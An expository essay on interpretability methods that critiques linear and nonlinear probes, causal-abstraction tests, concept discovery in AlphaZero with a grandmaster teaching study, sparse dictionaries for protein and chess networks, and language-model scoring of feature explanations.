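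The answer depends on 𝒱, so we still have to decide how strong the probe should be. One argument for linear probes is that each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can directly use whatever a linear probe can read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg mention this as a possible reason why networks develop linear representations. But the next layer contains an MLP, which can multiply s by t as a nonlinear probe can. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable test of what a single neuron can read, but it can miss information that the next layer can use.

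Voita and Titov, also in 2020, proposed measuring how hard a concept is to learn from a representation. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, repeating this until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent. It is short for a concept that a probe can learn from few examples, because the probe's predictions become useful early.

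Suppose the sender transmits 1,600 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800, and we compare two layers.

| Block | Labels | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | | 370 | 600 |

The probe ends up equally accurate on both layers, so comparing final accuracy would show no difference. The description length is shorter for layer A because the probe needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy. We still have to choose the kind of probe, but a large MLP that reaches high accuracy by memorising many examples will predict the early blocks poorly, which increases its description length.

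### Nonlinear maps can make interventions too easy

Interventions are the usual answer to doubts about probes, but they can also prove too little if the method is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show this for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The algorithm has intermediate values, such as whether two of the inputs are equal. The researcher looks for an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that rearranges a layer's activations so that certain coordinates hold one of these values. The test then works as follows:

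1. Run the network on two inputs and record their activations h and h′.
2. In φ(h), replace the coordinates for the intermediate value with those from φ(h′).
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹, put it into the network and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm gives when we swap its intermediate value in the same way.

The share of cases that pass is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Most studies allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm if the maps are not restricted. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, and another is that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

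The assumptions suggest why this happens. If every input produces a distinct activation vector, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm would have computed. If every output can be produced by some activation vector, the inverse map can convert the edited values into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

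Their experiments show that this problem arises in practice. With nonlinear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy exceeded 80% in randomly initialised networks. In a language task that requires working out which of two people receives something, the maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models. They also aligned the smallest trained Pythia models with an algorithm for this task, although those models can't solve it. As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. The complexity of the map needed may therefore partly reflect what a network has learned, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and restricting the test to linear maps would miss anything the network represents nonlinearly. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

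This undermines the Othello interventions less. In tests of causal abstraction, researchers usually train the alignment map to make the swaps produce the intended outputs. Li and colleagues trained their MLP probe only to recognise the board, so it couldn't learn which edits would produce the intended moves, yet the network still predicted legal moves for the edited boards. The linear intervention only adds a fixed direction multiplied by a chosen strength, so it is even less able to do the computation credited to the network.

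### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used sparse linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero. They took positions from 100,000 games in a chess archive and calculated the values of the Stockfish concepts and the 116 custom ones. For each concept, they trained probes on 20 blocks of the network at many stages of its training. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they used a lasso penalty to prevent overfitting. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns its weighted sum into a probability. They chose the strength of the penalty using validation positions and tested the probes on further positions.

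They compared the results with two controls. The first trains the same kind of probe on the network's input, to test whether the network has made a concept easier to read than it was in the input. The second replaces the concept with a random number for each position, to check that the probe is not just separating arbitrary points. This differs from the control task of Hewitt and Liang, whose random tags carry over to new sentences. A probe can't predict the random numbers for new positions, so this control can detect overfitting, but it can't measure how well a probe could learn a regular pattern that the network does not represent.

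The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input. For Stockfish's total evaluation of a position, R-squared was very low early in training but was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards after 64,000 training steps. This increase is better evidence of learning than the comparison with the input, because even an untrained network gives the probe more numbers to work with than the input does. The probes' capacity was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from changes in AlphaZero.

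Few concepts could be read perfectly, and McGrath and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, one of which is the probe itself. For example, the network might mark the opponent's queen, on whichever square it stands, when it can be captured. A probe with a strong sparsity penalty may use only the squares where this happens most often, and then its R-squared will be below 1 even though the network's activations contain all the information. Something similar may have happened with material. The probes could easily read either player's piece count from the input, but not the difference between the two. A linear probe could calculate the difference by subtracting one count from the other, so the sparsity penalty must have stopped it from using enough of the input.

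Another reason is that the network and the human-made concept may differ. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's evaluation were furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function does not need to account for such captures. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network must account for them. These errors pointed to a real difference between the two programs, although McGrath and colleagues expect most errors to be ordinary failures of the probe.

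In well-trained networks, the probes read threats and differences in material best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. The network may have discarded this information after using it, or it may have started to represent it nonlinearly. A stronger probe could help distinguish these possibilities, but it might learn to calculate threats itself. McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple for this reason and suggest description-length probing, among other methods, as a possible improvement. They also say that no particular R-squared between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a network represents a concept. Even a high score might come from a different quantity that correlates with the concept.

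### What changes when a probe explains a feature

These cautions apply only partly to explaining probes. We use a reading probe to test whether the network has computed a concept, so any computation by the probe itself makes the result harder to interpret. With an explaining probe, we already know that the network computes the feature, and we are testing whether a vocabulary contains enough information to predict it. If a strong probe predicts the feature on new inputs, the vocabulary does contain enough information, however much computation the probe does.

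Pimentel and colleagues' objection is therefore more useful here than it was for reading probes. To find out whether facts are missing, we need to measure the mutual information between the vocabulary and the feature, and a stronger probe gives a better lower bound on it. For a readable explanation, usable information is more relevant. If 𝒱 is the class of trees with at most four questions, usable information measures how much the vocabulary helps us predict the feature using rules that short.

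But a stronger explaining probe may also overfit, and even one that predicts new examples perfectly may be unreadable. Zhang acknowledges that people can't understand a forest's rules.

We can measure a probe's complexity by counting the bits needed to write it down. Choosing one of 700 facts takes about 9.5 bits. The rule for N3534 uses a single fact, so it takes about 9.5 bits plus a little more for the answers. A full tree of depth ten has 1,023 questions and takes about 9,700 bits, and a hundred such trees take about 970,000. Zhang's sample for N6674 probably had about 2,000 yes-or-no labels, which we could list in 2,000 bits. The trees Zhang fitted were probably smaller, and some facts take fewer bits to specify than others, but a forest would have to be hundreds of times smaller to take fewer bits than the labels it is supposed to explain.

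Voita and Titov's procedure would not detect this problem, because the sender never transmits the probe. The receiver trains an identical copy from the labels, so a huge forest does not lengthen the message if it learns quickly. This works for measuring how easily a probe can learn a concept from activations. If people have to read the explanation, we should also count the length of the rule.

Interventions also don't show whether a person can read an explanation. A forest or a large neural network that predicted neurons as well as Singh and colleagues' short trees would pass the same replacement test. The test shows that the predictions preserve the information the network uses, but the trees explain the neurons only because they are short enough to read.

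## How to show that a concept is new to humans

A test can prove that a concept is missing from a vocabulary, but the concept may still be familiar to people, like "Black opened on 13". To claim that no person has it, a researcher needs evidence about people as well as about the network.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) describes a physics experiment in which a familiar quantity explained what a network had learned beyond the first concept tested. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then removed known concepts from the data by reweighting the collisions so that, for example, every value of the particle's mass was equally common. In one version of the simulation, removing mass reduced the network's performance to chance. In another, the network still did somewhat better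 than chance because it was also using the rapidity difference, a standard quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons leave the collision. If the researchers had tested only mass, they might have concluded that the network had learned something new to physics.

### Familiar concepts that databases do not label

In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein language model that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They compared the dictionary entries with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Up to 2,548 entries per layer matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer. Other entries responded to coherent patterns that matched no annotation.

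A feature that matches no database label could represent a new concept, or the label could be missing from the database. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a known sequence motif, in a protein whose Swiss-Prot record did not mention it. Another database, InterPro, listed the motif for that protein, so the feature had revealed a gap in Swiss-Prot's labels.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Adams and colleagues used SAE entries from ESM-2 to predict properties such as a protein's stability at high temperatures. Some of the useful entries matched known sequence signals. Others had no known function, and the researchers could only suggest mechanisms for them. Testing a suggested mechanism would take a laboratory experiment, such as changing the amino acids where the entry is active and measuring whether the protein's stability changes. A positive result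 would show only that the pattern matters, so biologists would still have to check whether they already knew it under another name.

### Candidate concepts from AlphaZero's plans

Claims about what people know are easier to test in chess, because players have recorded their ideas for centuries and we can give today's best players new problems. McGrath and colleagues had looked inside AlphaZero for known human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack.

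They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a vector v in AlphaZero's activation space. The dot product of v with the activations is a feature in the sense used so far, and they try to find out whether it corresponds to a concept that people have or could acquire.

Common methods for finding such a vector need labelled examples of the concept. Freiesleben points out that they therefore can't find non-human concepts, since nobody could provide the examples. Schut and colleagues get their examples from AlphaZero's search instead. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. The researchers take the line of play it prefers and a worse line from the same tree. If AlphaZero prefers the first line because it increases something, the activations along that line should contain more of it. They therefore look for the vector that solves

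minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for all t ≤ T,

where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are a layer's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. As in the lasso, minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, sets most of them to zero. (Taken literally, v = 0 satisfies every constraint, so in practice the inequality needs a positive margin.)

The method reverses the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. It skips pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. It also adds worse lines that branch off at later moves, which narrows down the possible vectors. Still, one plan provides far fewer constraints than the 16,384 numbers in one of the layers studied, so many different vectors would satisfy those constraints.

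Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by using positions in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Such ideas are probably complex, but people may already know them.

### Teaching the candidates to another network

Most of the vectors found this way are useless or apply to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could help a weaker player. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the constraints. The weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested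 it on the rest.

A student might improve after any lesson from a much stronger player, so a second student was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on prototypes improved more. In the examples shown, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that otherwise took 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Filtering the candidate concepts by this comparison removed 97.6% of them.

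But the prototypes also helped the student more on random positions, so at least part of what it learned was not specific to the concept. Training another student on the prototypes of a different concept would be a stricter control. A concept humans already know could pass this filter if the student had not learned it yet.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

Schut and colleagues tested for novelty by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They computed the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The network's input had almost the same rank for both sets (728 and 730), so the difference does not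 seem to come from more varied positions.

They then measured how well each set could reconstruct a candidate vector. Let h₁, …, h_k be k basis vectors from the human games and a₁, …, a_k the same number from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

min ‖v − Σ β_i h_i‖² − min ‖v − Σ γ_i a_i‖²,

where each minimum is over the coefficients β_i or γ_i. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better. They kept a candidate only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of those that had passed the first filter.

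The score can be positive even if human games reconstruct the vector nearly as well. Suppose v has length 1 and the errors are 0.30 with the human basis and 0.28 with AlphaZero's. The score is then 0.02, and the candidate passes if the score is also positive for every other k. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which may give its basis an advantage. We could measure this advantage by calculating the score for concepts that every grandmaster knows. If many of them passed, the score would not be a good test of novelty.

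A deeper problem is that the test compares positions that arose in games, while the claim is about what people understand. Grandmasters may know an idea but avoid it because it is risky or takes too much time at the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that people play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, including limited time and energy, while AlphaZero learned to play the best moves. The test could also miss a concept that is new to humans, because human games may contain a pattern that activates a direction in AlphaZero's network even though no player has noticed it.

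### The study with grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were and randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

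| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth grandmaster, Schut and colleagues give a change of 6%, which does not match the counts.)

All four grandmasters improved, and their overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The first accounts for almost half of the additional correct answers, but without him the rate still rises from 33% to 49%. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two.

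Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The concepts also come from only four people, so they are not fully independent. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

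### What the grandmasters may have learned

Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts. They could have improved by practicing the format or by learning that the answer is often a quiet, counterintuitive move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for such moves, but argue that grandmasters are less susceptible because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster could also have jumped from 0 to 5 by working out what kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose.

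The AI student had a control for general learning, but the study describes no human control group. One solution would be to teach concept A to half of the players and concept B to the other half, then test everyone on both. Priming should raise both scores, while learning a concept should mainly raise the score for that concept. This test would need many more puzzles than the study's final phase, which had 51 in total. Suppose that practice alone raises the success rate to 35%. We would need about 260 puzzles in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 47% at the usual 5% significance level, even if all the answers were independent.

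The players may also have learned a new use for ideas they already had. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White is better after this trade because the pawn move has left the black king vulnerable. If the pawn had not moved to h6, White would be losing.

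Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material for a long-term advantage are both well-known ideas. Schut and colleagues agree, but say the grandmaster was surprised by how the two were combined in these positions. They define "superhuman knowledge" to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as well as knowledge that people lack, so a new combination qualifies. But of the four ways a concept can be missing, this example looks more like a rule that is hard to write down than a concept nobody has.

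A second puzzle for the same concept involves regrouping the pieces and sacrificing a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Their graph of how AlphaZero's concepts relate to known ones links this concept to "space" and "recapture", both of which players understand. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2.

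For the concept to meet Freiesleben's standard for a human concept, the grandmaster must be able to use it and communicate about it. Freiesleben adds that people can learn a concept to different degrees, as when a child can add positive numbers but not negative ones. Solving two of four puzzles might therefore count as partial use, but we have no evidence that the grandmaster could communicate the concept to someone else.

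A more direct test of novelty would use pairs of similar positions where AlphaZero's plan works in only one, such as the same position with and without the pawn on h6. Before any teaching, strong players would try to pick the one where it works. If they did no better than chance even with plenty of time, that would be evidence that they lacked the concept, whereas a missed move in a puzzle might just be an oversight. After the lesson, the players could try to explain the idea to colleagues who had not seen the puzzles. If the colleagues then sorted new pairs correctly, people would have learned something they could use and communicate. We would still want to check whether a short rule made of familiar chess concepts predicts the feature equally well.

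### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example because describing a new concept in old words tends to make it sound like something familiar. They suggest that a truly new concept may need its own term. Kim, who also worked on the chess study, developed this idea with Hewitt and Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). The paper proposes coining words both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts we want to teach machines. A good word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to be informative.

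In one method, researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They train that word's vector on examples of the intended behaviour, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made its answers more varied.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, extended this to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers also asked the model what a new word meant. They checked each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated to the new word but that have a similar effect on the model. A description can therefore pass this check without helping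 a person understand the word.

These experiments show that researchers can attach a word to a behaviour and then use the word to control the model. But people already had the concepts of flattery, wrong answers and short answers, so the experiments test whether we can teach our concepts to a model. Whether people can learn new concepts from a model remains untested. To test this, we could name a direction that nobody had labelled, such as one of the chess vectors, teach people the word from examples, and see whether they classify new cases the same way as one another and as the network.

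### Does the network have a concept at all?

We have assumed so far that a network can have a concept that people lack, which Boge disputes for present-day networks. On one account he draws on, a parrot has a concept of a colour only if it also has concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes. He argues that networks lack such systems of meaningful connections and instead develop functional concept proxies, which play the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others.

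One of Boge's examples is a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. Some of its units produced greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching these units off. He argues that if the network treats smudges as just another part of a bedroom, it has learned correlations between patterns of pixels and has no concept of a bed.

Freiesleben is more willing to speak of non-human concepts. Both philosophers discuss a picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after someone adds noise that people can't see. Freiesleben cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that such errors come from features that people don't use but that reliably predict the right class in ordinary images. A sweater's typical texture might be one such feature. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts of this kind than concepts people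 use.

Boge finds this interpretation contrived. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because the man was wearing a tiny bit of make-up, we would doubt the officer's ability to recognise faces before we credited the officer with alien concepts. Boge and Freiesleben disagree partly about what counts as a concept. Freiesleben requires only that a concept applies to some things and not to others, and that whoever has it can use it to perform certain tasks. Boge also requires it to connect meaningfully to other concepts. But even on Freiesleben's view, people might be able to understand a feature they do not use. For example, we could probably learn to recognise a sweater by its texture if we had a reason to.

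The answer matters less for whether people can learn something new from a network. Boge mentions the Rydberg formula, which described the pattern of lines in atomic spectra without explaining its cause. The formula had no concept of the atom, but Bohr later said that it had greatly influenced his atomic model, which used concepts unknown to Rydberg. In the same way, people could form a new concept by studying a feature that is only a proxy.

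Researchers would first have to make sure that the feature is worth studying. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. A network has the same problem when it relies on patterns that don't hold beyond its training and test data. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds because of features that do generalise but for which no person has a concept yet. Testing on new kinds of data can help distinguish the two cases, but it can't show that people lack the concept, because a familiar feature would generalise as well.

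Boge uses physics experiments to show how networks develop proxies, but the networks in those experiments recovered quantities that physicists already knew. In one experiment, Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a pendulum after compressing the data into three numbers. One number tracked the pendulum's damping constant, another its spring constant, and the third hardly changed. The researchers could recognise the first two by plotting them against the constants in the standard equation. If one of the numbers had tracked a quantity that nobody had thought of, they would have had nothing to plot it against. Someone would have had to vary the pendulum itself, find out which changes affected the number, and work out a definition from there.

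## What human concepts leave unexplained

Researchers might find every missing concept and a probe strong enough to use them, and so get a rule that predicts a feature almost perfectly on new inputs. That rule may still fail on other kinds of input, rely on concepts that the network never computes, or be too long for anyone to understand. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for all three problems in explanations of image classifiers in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*.

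### Explanations that change with the data

Ramaswamy and colleagues' main test case was a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. To explain a network in terms of concepts, researchers need images in which people have marked those concepts, and few collections of such images exist. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the scene network with two of them, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

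One method fits a linear probe with a lasso penalty to predict the network's output from the concepts marked in a dataset. For "hockey arena", the largest weights went to concepts such as grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but to plaything and road with Pascal. Network dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. For example, it labeled neuron 239 "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

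They also trained linear classifiers to detect 32 concepts from the network's activations. For the same concept, the weight vectors from the two image collections were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifiers detect different things. If two activations always rise and fall together, two classifiers may each put all their weight on a different one and still give the same answers. Testing each classifier on the other collection's images would show whether they detect different things.

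We should expect some change in the explanations from one dataset to another, because the best predictor depends on how often each input occurs. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and only the Pascal explanation of "corn field" gives weight to dogs. Researchers should therefore state which inputs a rule covers. Zhang's rules, for instance, come from random Othello games, and we don't know how well they would work in games between good players.

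The same problem affects explanations of language models. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that the choice of text corpus and examples changed the scores of SAE explanations more than the SAE's architecture did.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, it should be able to detect toilets reliably. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect the marked concepts from the activations of a general-purpose image network. They measured average precision, adjusted to make rare and common labels comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene types. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

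They then took ten random scene types and listed the five most heavily weighted concepts in each explanation. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to detect than the scene they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "toilet" scored 39.9% and the other four concepts scored between 9.6% and 18.8%.

The comparison somewhat favours the scene types, because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier trained on fixed activations. Switching to activations from a scene network made no significant difference, but a nonlinear probe might have detected more. Even so, the result shows how an explanation can predict a network's output well and still be wrong about how the network produces it. Bathrooms usually contain toilets, so "toilet" helps predict when the network will output "bathroom", even if the network relies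 on tiles and never detects the toilet.

### How many concepts people can use

For their third experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw an image with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. A program used their answers to score four possible classes, and the participants then guessed which class the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

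| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all four kinds of explanation helped. But if the groups were about equal in size, the gap between 64.8% and 60.0% is smaller than its standard error, so the study gives no good evidence that concepts helped more than examples.

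Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on participants' stated preferences. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Accuracy on the prediction task hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and the task didn't include longer lists, so we can't tell where accuracy would start to fall. Participants also had to find each concept in a photograph. Checking whether an opponent's piece is on a given square is much easier, so people could probably handle more concepts in Othello.

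### When a tree counts as a human explanation

A decision tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, but following it for one input requires answering at most ten questions. Someone with a printed copy could therefore predict a feature perfectly without any idea what the feature responds to.

Studies of how people use trees give mixed results. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted a program's decisions more accurately with a tree than with a text, yet preferred using the text. Those with more computer science experience favored trees more. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, described decision trees as logical, but some didn't want to see even a tree with two features and two layers when they first opened the program. One suggestion was to highlight only the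 branch that applies to the user's case, which makes a single prediction easier to follow but doesn't help anyone understand the whole rule.

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites an estimate that people can understand explanations with up to five to nine conditions. Trees with a depth limit of 20 gave explanations well above that range, and a path of ten questions is slightly above it. A complete rule is much longer than any one path. If a full tree of depth four predicts "active" in half of its 16 leaves, the rule for the feature joins eight paths of four conditions each, or 32 conditions in total. For random forests, *Conceptual Views on Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2023) tried several ways of reorganising the trees into formal concepts, each a set of objects together with the properties they share. The most compact version had about 5,000 formal concepts,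 still too many for a person to take in.

These studies don't establish a depth at which people stop understanding a tree, and that depth probably varies from tree to tree. A tree that checks ten squares of one diagonal in order is easier to remember than one with ten unrelated questions. Testing people directly would be better. We could count an explanation as human if people who have studied it can predict the feature on new inputs from memory, almost as well as the written rule does. They should also do better than people who spent the same time studying examples, since otherwise the explanation added nothing. The test inputs should include near misses, where a small change would switch the feature on or off.

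The rule for N3534 would pass easily because anyone can remember "an opponent's piece is on square 8". A tree with a thousand leaves would almost certainly fail unless readers noticed a simple pattern behind it, such as a minimum number of discs. That pattern would then replace the tree as the explanation.

### Chess dictionaries

In Othello, the board and the latest moves are enough to check most explanations. Chess programs also evaluate plans, threats and long-term advantages, and nobody has a complete list of concepts for these. Studies of chess networks in 2026 have dealt with this gap in different ways.

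*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given skill level. To choose among SAEs of different sizes, the researchers used 93 concepts that a program can label, 64 of which cover only where pieces stand. For each concept, they found the SAE entry that best separated positions with the concept from positions without it. They then kept the SAE with the highest scores overall, which had 16,384 entries.

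A dictionary needs at most 93 good entries to get a perfect score on this test, whatever the other 16,291 respond to. Testing whether a dictionary contains our concepts is a reasonable way to choose an SAE. But the test could not reveal a concept that we lack, because it doesn't measure how much of the dictionary our concepts explain.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, started from the features. They trained transcoders for the MLPs of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, and similar sparse dictionaries for its attention layers. To interpret a feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed a rule, and wrote a program to check it. They report how often the rule holds where the feature is active (which they call precision) and how often the feature is active where the rule holds (recall).

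The rule "an opponent's knight stands here" fits one early feature perfectly on both measures. A feature in layer 14 is harder to describe. Lin and colleagues interpret it as marking the starting square of the network's preferred move, which is true for 88.0% of its activations. But the feature is active on only 1.7% of such squares, so the rule's F1 is about 0.03. Only five of the 21 features they list have an F1 above 0.9, the threshold Zhang used.

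Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting and overly coarse rules. That is plausible, but the rule doesn't include the condition that determines which 1.7% of the squares activate the feature. That condition could be a familiar chess idea, an artefact of the dictionary, or a concept that no player has.

They also asked three chess players to rate how consistent each feature's activations were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for raw neurons. This supports using dictionaries, but a feature can look consistent to a player even if the best available rule for it is far too broad. *Chessformer* (2026) relies on inspection alone. It describes the 8,192 transcoder features of another chess network, Maia-3, as highly interpretable and annotates the first 20 in each layer. Taking the first 20 at least avoids picking the clearest ones, but without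 rules to test, readers have to judge the annotations by eye.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Researchers usually have another language model both explain a language model's features and score the explanations, as in the GPT-4 project mentioned earlier. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. Its score for an explanation is the share of new texts for which the scoring model correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

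A low score can have causes other than the feature itself. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives examples of features that scored 0.6 or less but mostly looked interpretable to people. It also reports eight features that scored above 0.9, even though none of the new passages written to activate them did so. For three of the eight, the way the passages began may explain the failure.

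The tests are often small, too. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests each description on four texts that activate the feature and four that don't, and scores it by the harmonic mean of the two success rates. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of texts, and its description fits all of those texts and 5% of the rest. If the four inactive texts are chosen at random and the judge makes no mistakes, the description has an 81% chance of a perfect score, even though only about 17% of the texts it fits activate the feature. This is the same problem as with balanced Othello positions, and the small sample makes it worse.

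A scorer may not even need the description. Chen studied stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In these tests, a model is given short texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. The texts that activate the feature are 17 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the description.

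The stored tests don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the inactive texts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be statistically significant. The language models' scores alone can't show whether they relied on this shortcut, but they probably didn't, because they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer.

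Chen also tested a commercial model called Jev on texts cut at random places, which removes the clue. Its predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it read the correct description, and 0.013 when it read another feature's. The descriptions therefore contain real information, though they leave most of the variation in activations unexplained. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o's interpretability ratings roughly matched people's, differing by no more than one point on a five-point scale for most of 100 sampled features.

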